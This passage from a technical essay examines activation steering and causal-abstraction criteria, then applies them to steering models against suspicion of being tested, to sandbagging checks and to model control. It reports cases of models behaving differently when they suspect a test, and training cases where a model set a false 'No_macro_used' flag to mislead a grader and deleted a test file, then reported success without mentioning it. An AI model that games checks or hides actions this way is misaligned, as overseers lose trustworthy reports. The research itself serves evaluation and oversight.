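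This is activation patching with a prediction attached. Interchange intervention accuracy is the proportion of such swaps for which the network gives the algorithm's answer. If the swap copies activations from a run on the same input, it is a null intervention, and the measure reduces to ordinary accuracy. Perfect agreement means that

$$\tau\big(\mathrm{Run}(\mathcal{L}_i)\big) = \mathrm{Run}\big(\mathcal{H}_{\omega(i)}\big)$$

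Here $\mathcal{L}$ is the network, $\mathcal{H}$ is the algorithm and $i$ is an edit to the network. The function $\omega$ translates the edit into a change to one of the algorithm's variables, and $\tau$ translates the network's state into values of those variables. Editing the network and then translating its state must give the same result as translating the edit and then running the algorithm with that change.

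*When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that such agreement alone doesn't show where in the network a variable is. Showing that also requires each variable to have a separate set of activations, or of directions after a change of coordinates.

Geiger and colleagues note that a network that passes this test can be steered through the variable, but that successful steering doesn't imply that the network would pass. An interchange intervention uses values from runs on real inputs, while a steering vector can have any length, as the function vectors did.

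### When the map does the computing

With a flexible enough change of coordinates, a network can pass the test without using the variable. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) gives an example based on the same task, in which a circuit stores two bits. The first, $d_1$, records whether the first pair matches. The second, $d_2$, already holds the final answer. The output copies $d_2$, and no later computation uses $d_1$.

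Now define a new variable that is 1 when $d_1$ and $d_2$ are equal and 0 otherwise. It always correctly gives the result for the second pair. To change the result for the first pair while holding this new variable fixed, we have to change $d_2$ as well. For AA BC, the edits give:

| Edit | $d_1$ | $d_2$ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0 | No |
| Change $d_1$ alone | 0 | 0 | No |
| Change the first result in the new coordinates | 0 | 1 | Yes |

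The last row matches the algorithm's prediction, and the same will happen for every input. But the change of coordinates, not the circuit, worked out the new answer from the new result and wrote it into $d_2$.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that this can happen in almost any network. Their theorem allows any invertible change of coordinates at each layer, however complicated, and considers only edits whose values come from real inputs. It then states that any algorithm for a task is an abstraction of any network that solves the task, given four further assumptions:

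- The set of possible inputs is countable, as it is for text.
- Different inputs always produce different activations at every layer.
- At every layer, some activation leads to each possible output.
- The network is large enough, and has enough layers in the right order, to fit the algorithm's variables.

Because each activation identifies its input, the map can in effect recover the input, compute the algorithm's answer after the swap, and output an activation that makes the network give that answer.

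In practice, flexible maps can reach high interchange intervention accuracy even on untrained networks. Sutter and colleagues trained such maps for small Pythia language models on the Mary and John task from the debate about dormant pathways, using an algorithm whose only variable was the order in which the names appear. Accuracy was near 100% for models with random weights, which can't do the task. In a small network for the symbol-pair task, also with random weights, it was over 80%, where guessing would give about 50%. Linear maps, which can only rotate the activations, did much worse on untrained networks. In the largest Pythia model tested, with 410 million parameters, the linear map's accuracy rose roughly in step with the model's own ability at the task during training.

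Sutter and colleagues call the choice between linear and flexible maps a dilemma, and know of no principled way to trade a map's accuracy against its complexity. Some concepts may not have a linear representation, so linear maps could miss them, but a high score with a flexible map may reflect only what the map has learned.

Fixed steering vectors carry little risk of supplying the answer themselves. Shih and colleagues, for instance, computed their edit to the hidden bit from averages over other examples, rather than training it on the desired next answer. The edit also didn't depend on the next move, so it couldn't have contained a look-up table. Steering with a trained network is riskier, because that network might compute the answer itself and leave the language model only to output it.

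Geiger, Harding and Icard accept the theorem but don't think it makes causal abstraction useless. Even a contrived map lets someone control the network in the way the algorithm predicts, but in their view it fails as an explanation because it is unlikely to predict what the network does on new kinds of input. Sutter and colleagues' results support this, since the flexible map's accuracy was low when the test sentences contained names that weren't in the training sentences. So the swaps should include inputs unlike those used to find the map or the steering vector.

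### When nobody knows the rule

Most steered concepts have no rule like the one for the card. In *Surgical Activation Steering via Generative Causal Mediation*, Sankaranarayanan, Zur and colleagues (2026) use patching to choose which attention heads to steer. They copy a head's output from a prompt that asks for verse into one that asks for prose, and measure how much more likely the verse answer becomes. This often works better than choosing heads at random. When they added a steering vector to make Qwen-14B refuse requests, the average success rate was 46% with heads chosen by patching and 25% with random heads. But a judge scores only whether the answer is in verse or hesitates to comply, so the score doesn't show whether steering changed the concept or just pushed the model towards a style of answer.

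We can test several consequences of a concept without a complete rule for it. If an edit makes a model represent a request as harmful, the model should refuse it. It should also answer yes when asked whether the request is harmful, group it with harmful requests when sorting, and choose a harmless request over it when asked which is safer to answer. A steering vector that only makes refusals more likely would pass the first test and probably fail the last.

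*Hidden APIs in Language Models* (Ma, Luo and colleagues, 2026) turns this idea into a method that needs no labels. The researchers let the model form an internal state and only then choose at random what to ask it to do next. They compare states by the answers they lead to across many such requests. Two states that lead to the same answer now can lead to different answers later. In a blind test on 16 models, each with one of four known internal designs, the method identified the design correctly in 14. Its conclusions still depend on which later requests the researchers include.

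### A fourth criterion?

One could regard all this as measuring effectiveness properly. Effectiveness requires a variable to keep its new value whatever else we set at the same time, including the next move or question. The move-swap control therefore tests the same edit under different settings. We also always measure effectiveness by reading the attribute from something produced later, such as a picture or a text. If a model refuses a request but classifies it as harmless, the two readings conflict, and the natural conclusion is that the edit didn't set the concept to "harmful".

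An edit can set a variable correctly without having the right effect on later computation. When Joe's homework is set to 2, effectiveness requires only that his homework is 2. His score becomes 1.9 because of the equation for the score, so a method that left the score at 1.5 would set the homework correctly but get the counterfactual wrong. Similarly, in the card example, an edited model might always state the new hidden bit correctly and still apply the next move wrongly. More readings of the hidden bit would not reveal this error.

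The second argument seems stronger, although the new requirement isn't an axiom like the other three. Those axioms can't show whether the equations are right, whereas the new test compares the result with the predictions of one particular set of equations. It can therefore detect the error when the generator enlarges the heart whenever it adds a pacemaker, because the equations specify that the heart stays the same. It can also give the wrong result if the equations are wrong. For example, a model may treat harmful requests from doctors differently. If it answers a doctor after the value is set to "harmful", the edit may have worked exactly as intended, even though the researcher's rule predicted a refusal.

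## What failures mean for testing and controlling models

Steering can fail one of the criteria and still be useful, depending on what it is for. A developer who wants a chatbot to flatter people less doesn't mind if a steered answer also differs from the original in other ways, as long as it is good. But if a developer steers a model to find out how it would behave if it didn't suspect a test, the steered answers stand in for behaviour that nobody has observed. The developer can then easily mistake a side effect of steering for that behaviour.

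### Steering against the suspicion of a test

Before releasing a model, developers test it in invented situations where it could do something harmful, such as help a user commit a crime. A model that recognises the test may behave better than it would in real use, and it may not say that it has recognised the test. Anthropic looked for such recognition in its model Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026), using a network that describes activations in words. After it removed transcripts that openly mentioned testing, 7.6% of the model's turns showed signs of recognising a test, mostly only in the activations. Another 9.4% were ambiguous. In real coding sessions, seven of about 2,700 turns showed such signs.

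Newer models may recognise tests more often. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned the possibility of a test significantly more often than earlier models, and that its activations largely distinguished tests from real use. So far, Anthropic has found only modest effects on its behaviour.

Telling a model that the situation is real might only make it more suspicious. Steering doesn't change the text, so a developer can subtract a vector for "being tested" and see whether the model behaves worse. Anthropic included an experiment of this kind in its system card (a published report on a new model's abilities and risks) for Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025. It repeated the experiment on Claude Opus 4.8 in May 2026 and on Claude Mythos 5 a month later.

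For Claude Opus 4.6, in February 2026, Anthropic made the vectors by subtracting activations on contrasting prompts:

| Vector | What the prompts contrast |
|---|---|
| Evaluation awareness | A variety of instructions indicating a test, and others indicating real use |
| Evaluation awareness, dialogue form | The same instructions, each followed by a generic user message |
| Testing vs. conversation | One sentence about an AI being tested in a simulated conversation, and one about an AI having a conversation |
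| Fiction vs. real | One sentence that calls the scenario fictional, and one that calls it real |
| Random controls | Pairs such as "The train arrived at the station" and "The train left the station" |

Anthropic subtracted the vectors at a strength of 0.1, which made each one a tenth as long as an average activation in the middle layer. This was roughly the highest strength possible before the model's output began to degenerate. Anthropic then ran several narrow tests and automated audits, in which another model plays out invented situations with the model under test.

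In the audits, only the testing-versus-conversation vector had more than a small effect. Subtracting it made Opus 4.6 mention tests less often and misbehave more. Its misbehaviour rate was then higher than unsteered Opus 4.5's but lower than unsteered Sonnet 4.5's. Cooperation with misuse and compliance with an operator's harmful instructions increased most. In separate tests of blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime, misbehaviour stayed near zero with every vector. Flattery and helping an operator mislead users also stayed near zero.

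For Mythos Preview, Anthropic used three new vectors, built from generated prompts about agents that recognise a test, agents whose output is monitored, and agents that behave differently when observed. Subtracting these vectors from an early version of the model made it mention tests less and misbehave more, though still less than the unsteered Opus 4.6. Again, the main change was that the model cooperated more with misuse. Deception scores rose slightly, but no transcript scored above 4 out of 10.

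Experiments on other companies' models have found larger effects. *Linear Control of Test Awareness Reveals Differential Compliance in Reasoning Models* (2025) reports that Qwen3 carried out harmful tasks twice as often when steered to be less aware of being tested. The effect varied between models.

Anthropic gives two interpretations of the Opus 4.6 result. One is that the deployed model may cooperate with misuse more often than it does in ordinary tests. The other is that considering whether it is being tested may be part of how the model recognises misuse, in which case it would also consider this when a real user attempted something harmful.

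If the second reading is right, even a perfect edit would mislead, because it would show what the model does without the suspicion, and the deployed model would have it. To find out whether that reading is right, somebody would have to measure how often the suspicion arises in real attempts at misuse, which better steering can't do. The seven turns in 2,700 don't measure this, because they come from coding sessions, and Anthropic notes that the rate could be higher in real situations with more at stake.

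### If the suspicion survives the edit

Suppose that the suspicion does matter and does disappear in deployment. The steered model may still represent the situation as a test, which would be a failure of effectiveness. If $q$ is the share of transcripts in which the edit removes the suspicion, and $r$ stands for rates of misbehaviour, then

$$r_{\text{steered}} = (1 - q)\,r_{\text{aware}} + q\,r_{\text{unaware}}$$

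Say the model misbehaves 2% of the time when it suspects a test and 10% when it doesn't. An edit that works in half of the transcripts gives a rate of 6%, which understates the problem by 4 points. (The formula assumes that the edit has no side effects, and that the transcripts where it works are like the others.)

Anthropic checked for this in the blackmail test of Opus 4.6. It took 50 random tokens from each transcript, had a network describe their activations in words, and counted the model as aware of the test if any description mentioned being evaluated. Steering almost eliminated open mentions of a test. Awareness measured from activations also fell substantially but remained fairly common. Steering seems to have suppressed what the model wrote about tests more than what it represented. Shih and colleagues set out to detect this difference between pushing a model toward an answer and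 changing its internal state.

So the near-zero rate of blackmail is somewhat reassuring, but less than it seems. If 100 steered transcripts contained no blackmail, for example, the true rate under steering would probably be below 3%. But if the edit removed the suspicion in only 30 of them, the rate without suspicion could still be as high as 10%.

The activation measure may also exaggerate how much awareness remains. If the describing network wrongly mentions evaluation for 2% of tokens, and its mistakes are independent, then $1 - 0.98^{50}$, or 64%, of 50-token transcripts with no awareness would be counted as aware. Running the same measure on real conversations would show how large this error is.

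The measure of suspicion must come from different prompts than the steering vector. Subtracting $v$ will always lower the awareness score from a probe that reads along $v$, just as SAE-Rad's clamp always changed the token. On Mythos Preview, Anthropic compared the written descriptions with a separate probe for evaluation and found only a weak correlation. When two measures correlate that weakly, an edit can look effective on one and ineffective on the other.

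Some conclusions hold even if steering fails the test of effectiveness. Anthropic also used steering to look for sandbagging, which means deliberately doing badly on a test of dangerous abilities. It subtracted the evaluation vectors and refusal vectors while Opus 4.6 worked on two sets of biology tasks. A clear rise in the score would have revealed a hidden ability however the edit worked, because a model can't answer hard questions reliably without the knowledge. The scores didn't change significantly, which is evidence against sandbagging only to the extent that the edits removed the model's suspicion that it was being tested or its reluctance to answer.

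### If the edit removes more than the suspicion

A side effect could push the estimate the other way. If the vector also encodes some of the model's tendency to refuse harmful requests, subtracting it makes the model more likely to help criminals than it will be in deployment, where that tendency is intact.

Random vectors had much smaller effects on Opus 4.6 than the testing-versus-conversation vector did, which rules out the possibility that any vector of the same size makes the model less careful. But sentences about trains have little to do with safety, so these controls can't show whether the effect is specific to tests. A stricter control would be to subtract a vector for distrusting the user. If that raised cooperation with misuse just as much but left the model's suspicion of a test in place, the original result would be poor evidence about testing.

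The testing-versus-conversation vector needs a control like this because it comes from a single pair of sentences, one of which also calls the conversation simulated. The vector averaged over many prompts should isolate the idea of evaluation better, yet it had a much smaller effect on misbehaviour. The single-pair vector's larger effect may come partly from something other than the idea of evaluation. Or the averaged vector may have been less effective overall, since it also reduced mentions of tests less. The Opus 4.6 results fit either explanation.

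*Steering towards “automated grading” degrades alignment*, a blog post about Qwen3.6-27B, shows one way to split such a vector into parts. The vector comes from pairs of prompts, one stating that a program will grade the answers and the other that a person will evaluate them. Adding it made the model behave worse. But the prompts differ in both the judge and the standard, because programs tend to check correctness and people tend to judge quality. The researchers made a direction for each difference and removed the part it shared with the other. Each remaining direction had a cosine similarity of about 0.45 with the original vector, so each accounts for about a fifth of its squared length. The researchers then compared steering with each direction separately and with a random vector of the original's length. The original vector had almost no overlap with a direction for merely mentioning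 grading, so it does not simply represent the mention of grading.

Null edits can detect side effects that nobody thought to test with a control vector. In a real conversation where the model shows no sign of suspecting a test, subtracting the suspicion should change nothing. If the steered model becomes more willing to help with harmful requests there too, the vector removes something that the deployed model relies on. Neither card reports such a run among its steering experiments. A weaker version would need no new conversations. Since 83% of Mythos Preview's audit turns showed no awareness, Anthropic could compare the effect of steering on those turns with its effect on the rest. If the effect were the same size in both groups, removing awareness couldn't have caused it.

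A failure of reversibility matters less, since nobody needs the original transcript back. Adding the vector is still a useful check of its sign, because it should make the model mention tests more and misbehave no more than before. The refusal vector discussed earlier reduced refusals whether researchers added or subtracted it, so someone who had only subtracted it would have drawn the wrong conclusion. The two cards describe only subtraction. Where misbehaviour is already near zero, adding the vector can hardly reduce it, so the check would work best on the misuse scenarios.

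### If the steered state is unlike deployment

An edit could cleanly remove the model's suspicion that it is being tested and still leave the model in a state that never occurs in real use. Anthropic chose the edit's strength by watching for degenerate output, which catches only visible damage. Each edit is about a tenth of an activation's length, but edits at many layers can add up to much more because each layer passes its activation on to the next. It would help to measure the distance between the model's activations in tests and in matching real conversations, and to repeat the experiment with an edit of that size.

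*avoiding steering awareness by optimizing steering* raises the worry that a model may notice the steering during a high-stakes steering experiment, such as the Opus 4.6 experiment. People who edit a model's activations are usually studying it, so a model that noticed the edit would have a new reason to suspect a test. Anthropic could also search its activation descriptions for signs of this.

The best safeguard is probably to check steering results against methods that don't steer, because those methods have different errors. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* reports that removing instructions that ask a model to reflect on its own thinking eliminated evaluation awareness, even in capable models. In such a test, the model's activations come from an ordinary prompt. Changing the prompt can also have side effects, but if it raises misbehaviour about as much as steering does,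 both results become more believable.

Anthropic compared Mythos Preview's alignment scores across audit scenarios without steering. Some scenarios, such as those where the model faces shutdown, produced a lot of unspoken awareness, but the model's scores on them were not obviously different from its scores on the others. This is only an association, and the scenarios differ in many ways besides awareness, but it makes a very large effect of awareness less likely.

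Suspecting a test doesn't always improve a model's behaviour. In some transcripts from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, the model complied even though descriptions of its activations indicate that it took the situation for a fake test of whether it would refuse. In others, it recognised a test and behaved well. Most of these transcripts came from an early version of the model, and Anthropic chose them because its monitoring had flagged them as concerning, so they don't show how common either pattern is. But if removing the suspicion makes the model behave worse in some situations and better in others, the average could show little change.

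### How often, and why this answer

A valid intervention is enough to show that subtracting a vector raises the rate at which a model cooperates with misuse. This requires running the same scenarios with and without the edit, enough times to average out chance. The result holds whatever the vector represents. By contrast, the claim that a particular refusal happened because the model suspected a test is a counterfactual about one run.

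Even exactly measured rates aren't enough to settle such a claim. Suppose a model refuses a request in 90% of runs, and in 80% after an edit that removes the suspicion and nothing else. We want to know how many of the original refusals depended on the suspicion. The edited model complies in 20% of runs, and the original model would have complied in somewhere between none and half of those. So the edit changed between 10% and 20% of all runs from refusal to compliance, which is between 11% and 22% of the original refusals. At least 78% of the original refusals would have happened anyway, but we can't identify which ones from the rates.

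Holding the sampling noise fixed can identify individual refusals, as long as we accept the sampler's way of turning noise into words. In an audit, the model that plays the user also adds randomness, so its noise has to be the same in both runs. Once the two transcripts diverge, that model will be responding to different messages, and later events may depend on what it happens to do.

Matched noise can also make a comparison of rates more precise, though the comparison doesn't require it. Suppose misbehaviour rises from 5% to 7% in 1,000 runs of each kind. With independent runs, the standard error of the difference is about 1.1 points, so the increase could well be chance. If the runs use matched noise, and 3% change from good to bad while 1% change from bad to good, the standard error is about 0.6 points and the increase is fairly clear. The added precision matters when effects are as modest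 as Anthropic's.

A case from the training of Mythos Preview shows what explaining a single output would require. The model had to complete a task without using macros. It used them anyway, and added a line at the top of the script that set the variable No_macro_used to True. The script never used the variable. Signalling to checkers and misleading a grader appear in the descriptions of the model's activations but not in its written reasoning.

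A representation of a grader may have caused the model to write the line, but Anthropic states that it didn't test whether this representation had any causal effect on the output. One could test this by removing the representation, rerunning the model from just before that line with the same noise, and checking whether the line disappears. The line should stay if the edit in the same place is null or uses a random vector of the same length. The edited model should also go on to behave as if nobody were checking, for example by not adding a different false label further down.

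In a related case, the model deleted a test file despite being told not to modify test files, and later reported success without mentioning the deletion. The descriptions referred to grading at about 10% of tokens, but Anthropic found no SAE features for awareness of a grader. Anthropic trusts the descriptions and suspects that its SAEs are too small to contain one. Anthropic may be right, but an intervention on a representation would be especially useful when two methods disagree about whether it is present.

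In June 2026, Anthropic did steer Mythos 5 against grader awareness and found that this affected how the model communicated in coding environments. The result supports a general claim about the representation's influence, but it doesn't explain the variable in the macro script, which a different model wrote.

### Steering as a means of control

A developer who wants a model to flatter people less needs steering to be effective above all, meaning that it reduces flattery while keeping answers accurate and useful. The steered answer doesn't have to match what the model would have said if it were less inclined to flatter. Reversibility hardly matters, because the developer can turn steering off and generate a new answer from the original prompt.

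Composition still matters in the looser sense that steering should have little effect on requests the model already handles well. Siu and colleagues test for this when they search for steering vectors, and normally discard any candidate direction that changes the model's output probabilities on a set of ordinary, harmless instructions by more than a fixed limit. They still found severe side effects with poor combinations of method, model and behaviour, and they cite earlier work in which steering a model's refusals also made it less truthful.

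Steering can also be useful for control despite errors that make its outputs unreliable as counterfactuals. If a vector shifts answers the wrong way on a third of test questions, as in the multiple-choice experiments described earlier, the individual answers can't be taken as what the model would have said. A developer might still accept the vector if answers to the other two thirds improve enough. But average improvement is a poor measure of protection against misuse, because attackers will look for the prompts on which steering fails.

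Developers can also control a model by giving it an instruction or training it further, so steering needs to be compared with those methods. Bhalla and colleagues compared steering with prompting on four models, from GPT2-small to Llama3-8b. They wrote 210 open-ended prompts, such as a request for a favourite joke, that could be answered with many different topics. They then steered the models towards simple topics and scored whether the topic appeared and whether the text remained coherent.

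Steering often made the text less coherent, and plain prompting did better. The best steering methods use the model's own vocabulary as a list of directions, so the direction for "coffee" comes from how the model produces that word. SAEs did worse, which Bhalla and colleagues attribute largely to wrong labels. They blame the weaker results of probes and ordinary steering vectors on accidental correlations in the data. They regard their tests as a kind of upper limit on what the methods can do, since the prompts and topics were so easy. They note similar results from AxBench, Wu and colleagues' 2025 benchmark of whether steering is a viable alternative to other ways of controlling a model.

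Instructions unsurprisingly do well, since models get a lot of practice following them in training. Instructions also produce the kind of activations that later layers normally receive, while an added vector often doesn't. Bhalla and colleagues used small models and simple topics, so we can't infer from their results how steering would compare with instructions on the largest current models.

How steering compares with fine-tuning depends on what the intervention is meant to change. In the face classifiers discussed earlier, retraining on edited pictures removed about three times as many of the remaining errors as deleting a direction did. That result favours fine-tuning for control, but making the pictures required steering. Fine-tuning can also have wide side effects, as instruction tuning did in the experiment with Wikipedia prompts.

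Steering has an advantage where words don't work. For example, the attack-resistant Llama model complied under steering but not after a forced opening. Steering would have a similar advantage in reducing a model's suspicion that it is being tested, if any instruction to ignore that suspicion makes it stronger. A developer can also turn a steering vector on for one conversation and off for the next, without maintaining two versions of the model.

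How much steering harms general ability depends heavily on its strength. At a strength of 0.1, Opus 4.6 did about as well on the two sets of biology tasks as in a control run. Anthropic couldn't have gone much higher without producing more degenerate text, so a behaviour that needs stronger steering would probably come with a noticeable loss of ability.

### Are these the right criteria?

The criteria come from work on images whose attributes have known values, such as which digit is shown or its hue, which a program can measure. "Suspects a test" has no agreed scale, and a model might represent a conversation as probably real but slightly odd. One could therefore argue that effectiveness requires steering to produce a value that isn't defined.

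This is a real difficulty for the claim as well as the criterion. Saying that a model would have complied if it hadn't suspected a test specifies the altered value, "doesn't suspect a test", and implies that the model had a different value before. We can't tell whether that claim is true unless we can tell when a model is in that state. A rough scale with two or three levels would be enough for most purposes. Claims that don't specify such a value, such as "this vector raises compliance", don't need the scale.

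Another complaint is that the standard looks badly designed because worthless methods can pass two of its three tests, composition and reversibility. Returning the input unchanged passes both perfectly, and a random vector can pass both if one tests it at zero strength and undoes it at the same layer.

Doing nothing passes the composition and reversibility tests but fails effectiveness, so the scores have to be read together. The complaint that the tests are too easy to pass is stronger against the way people apply them to steering. Some checks can't fail, such as undoing an edit in the code or clamping a feature to its own value with the error restored, so passing them gives no evidence about the concept. Reporting such passes would make steering look better than it is. It is more useful to run tests that can fail, such as applying the usual edit to an input that already has the attribute,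 or making a round trip that starts from the finished output.

A scientist might add that useful experiments in other fields rarely meet such a standard. A drug trial compares groups, so it can't show what would have happened to a particular patient without the drug. When a geneticist disables a gene in a mouse, other genes may compensate, so more than one thing changes. Neurologists can't reverse a stroke to confirm which abilities it took away, but they have learned a great deal about the brain from studying strokes.

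Drug trials support claims about average effects, and such claims don't need the three criteria in steering either. To claim that a particular gene was responsible for an effect, biologists use controls that somewhat resemble the criteria. They measure whether the gene's protein is gone. In surgical experiments, some animals get a sham operation, with the anaesthetic and the incision but without the change under study. Geneticists also put a working copy of the gene back to see whether the lost function returns. They don't expect a mouse to return to exactly its former state, and steering researchers needn't expect a text to do so.

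The criteria are therefore a poor overall grade for a steering method, because different uses need different ones:

| Use of steering | Composition | Reversibility | Effectiveness | What else it needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Show that a vector changes how often something happens | No | No | No | Random vectors of the same size, and enough runs |
| Reveal a hidden ability | No | No | Only if the score doesn't rise | Random vectors of the same size |
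| Estimate behaviour in deployment | Yes, on real conversations without the suspicion | No, but check the sign | Yes, with other attributes unchanged | Activations like those in deployment, and agreement with other methods |
| Explain why a model gave one answer | Yes | Yes, for whatever the edit shouldn't erase | Yes, with other attributes unchanged | The same random draws, and later steps that follow from the new value |
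| Reduce a behaviour in a deployed model | Roughly, on requests the model already handles well | No | Yes, without harmful side effects | A comparison with prompting and fine-tuning, and tests against attackers |
| Make training data that separates two attributes | No | No | Yes, for both attributes | A test of the trained model on real data |
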